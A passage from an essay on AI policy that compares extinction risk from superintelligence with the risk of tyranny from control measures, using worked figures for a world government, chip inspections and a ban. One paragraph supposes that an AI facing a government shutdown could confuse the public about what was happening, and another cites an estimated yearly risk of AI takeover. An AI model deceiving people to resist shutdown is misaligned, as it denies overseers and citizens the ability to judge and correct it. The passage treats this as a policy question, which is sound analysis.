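| *T* × *B*, with *B* = 0.5 | 12.5 points | 12.5 points | 0.5 points |
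| Worthwhile? | Yes | No | Yes |

The alarmed official should support the world government and the skeptic should oppose it, even though they agree completely about tyranny. The skeptic could support it only if tyranny seemed less than about a sixteenth as bad as extinction. The last column uses invented figures for chip inspections. On those figures, the inspections add so little to the risk of tyranny that the skeptic can support them.

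The alarmed official should compare the world government with inspections as well as with doing nothing. If inspections cut the risk of catastrophe from 50 to 30 percent, a world government would cut it by only 5 more points, while adding 24 points to the risk of tyranny, which count as 12 points of catastrophe risk. The official should then choose inspections. If inspections cut the risk only to 45 percent, a world government would cut it by another 20 points, and the official should choose the world government.

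People will also disagree about *B*. Most people under Stalin wanted to go on living, which suggests that tyranny is usually much less bad than extinction for those who live through it. Longtermists have more reason to set *B* close to 1 if the tyranny would be permanent, because it could ruin nearly all of the future they want to protect. A tyranny that collapsed after fifty years would matter much less to them, although it would take up most of the remaining life of nearly everyone now alive. If a ruler could keep people alive in constant pain, *B* could be greater than 1.

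### What the comparison leaves out

None of Torges's largest routes to tyranny requires a safety regime, and several become easier when countries and companies are racing. A ban on superintelligence might therefore reduce the risks of both catastrophe and tyranny. If it lowered the chance of superintelligence this century from 80 to 40 percent, the chance of control by a few people would fall from 14 to 7 percent. Even if enforcing the ban added 5 points of new risk, the total risk of tyranny would be 12 percent, still lower than before. Bostrom similarly suggested that a careful early project might prevent a worse one.

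This works only if the ban applies to governments as well as companies. If officials stopped everyone else but kept their own superintelligence project, they would create the kind of small, powerful group that Torges fears.

The formula also treats catastrophe and tyranny as separate events, but one can lead to the other. Christiano points out that if a government took drastic action to shut down AI, the AI could confuse people about what was happening. An ordinary person might not know whether the problem was a dangerous AI or a government abusing its power. A would-be dictator could exploit the same confusion by inventing an AI emergency. Citizens who had learned to distrust such claims might then resist the response to a real emergency. Whether the emergency was real or invented, it would help to have inspectors whose findings people outside the government could check.

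Both outcomes may be irreversible, which is a reason to begin with measures that people can undo and wait for better evidence before taking harsher ones. But on Christiano's figures, a year without action carries about a 10 percent risk of a takeover. If the true risk is one in a thousand, spending a year testing inspections before anyone builds a stronger authority adds little danger. The case for waiting therefore depends on the same disputed forecasts as the case for control.

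Finally, the people who choose the numbers may gain power from them. A security agency that wants more cameras can use 50 percent instead of 3, and nobody can prove it is lying. A company that wants to avoid inspections can use 3 percent and exaggerate the danger of tyranny. Christiano's advice is harder to dismiss as self-interest, because he sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation yet wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their secrets. His estimates could still be wrong, but he is more credible than an official asking for a larger budget.

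Forecasters can also mislead without wanting power, because of whom they ask. Fisher and Severini note that Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* relied on surveys in which about 68 percent of respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run. People at such conferences are more likely than others to take superintelligence seriously. Fisher and Severini want a wider range of experts in these debates, since much of the disagreement is about history and how technology changes. A legislature could ask several groups for estimates, including people who expect to be inspected and people who fear the inspectors, and require each group to publish its reasons. The agency that would run the controls should not make the official estimate, just as the police do not decide whether suspects are guilty.
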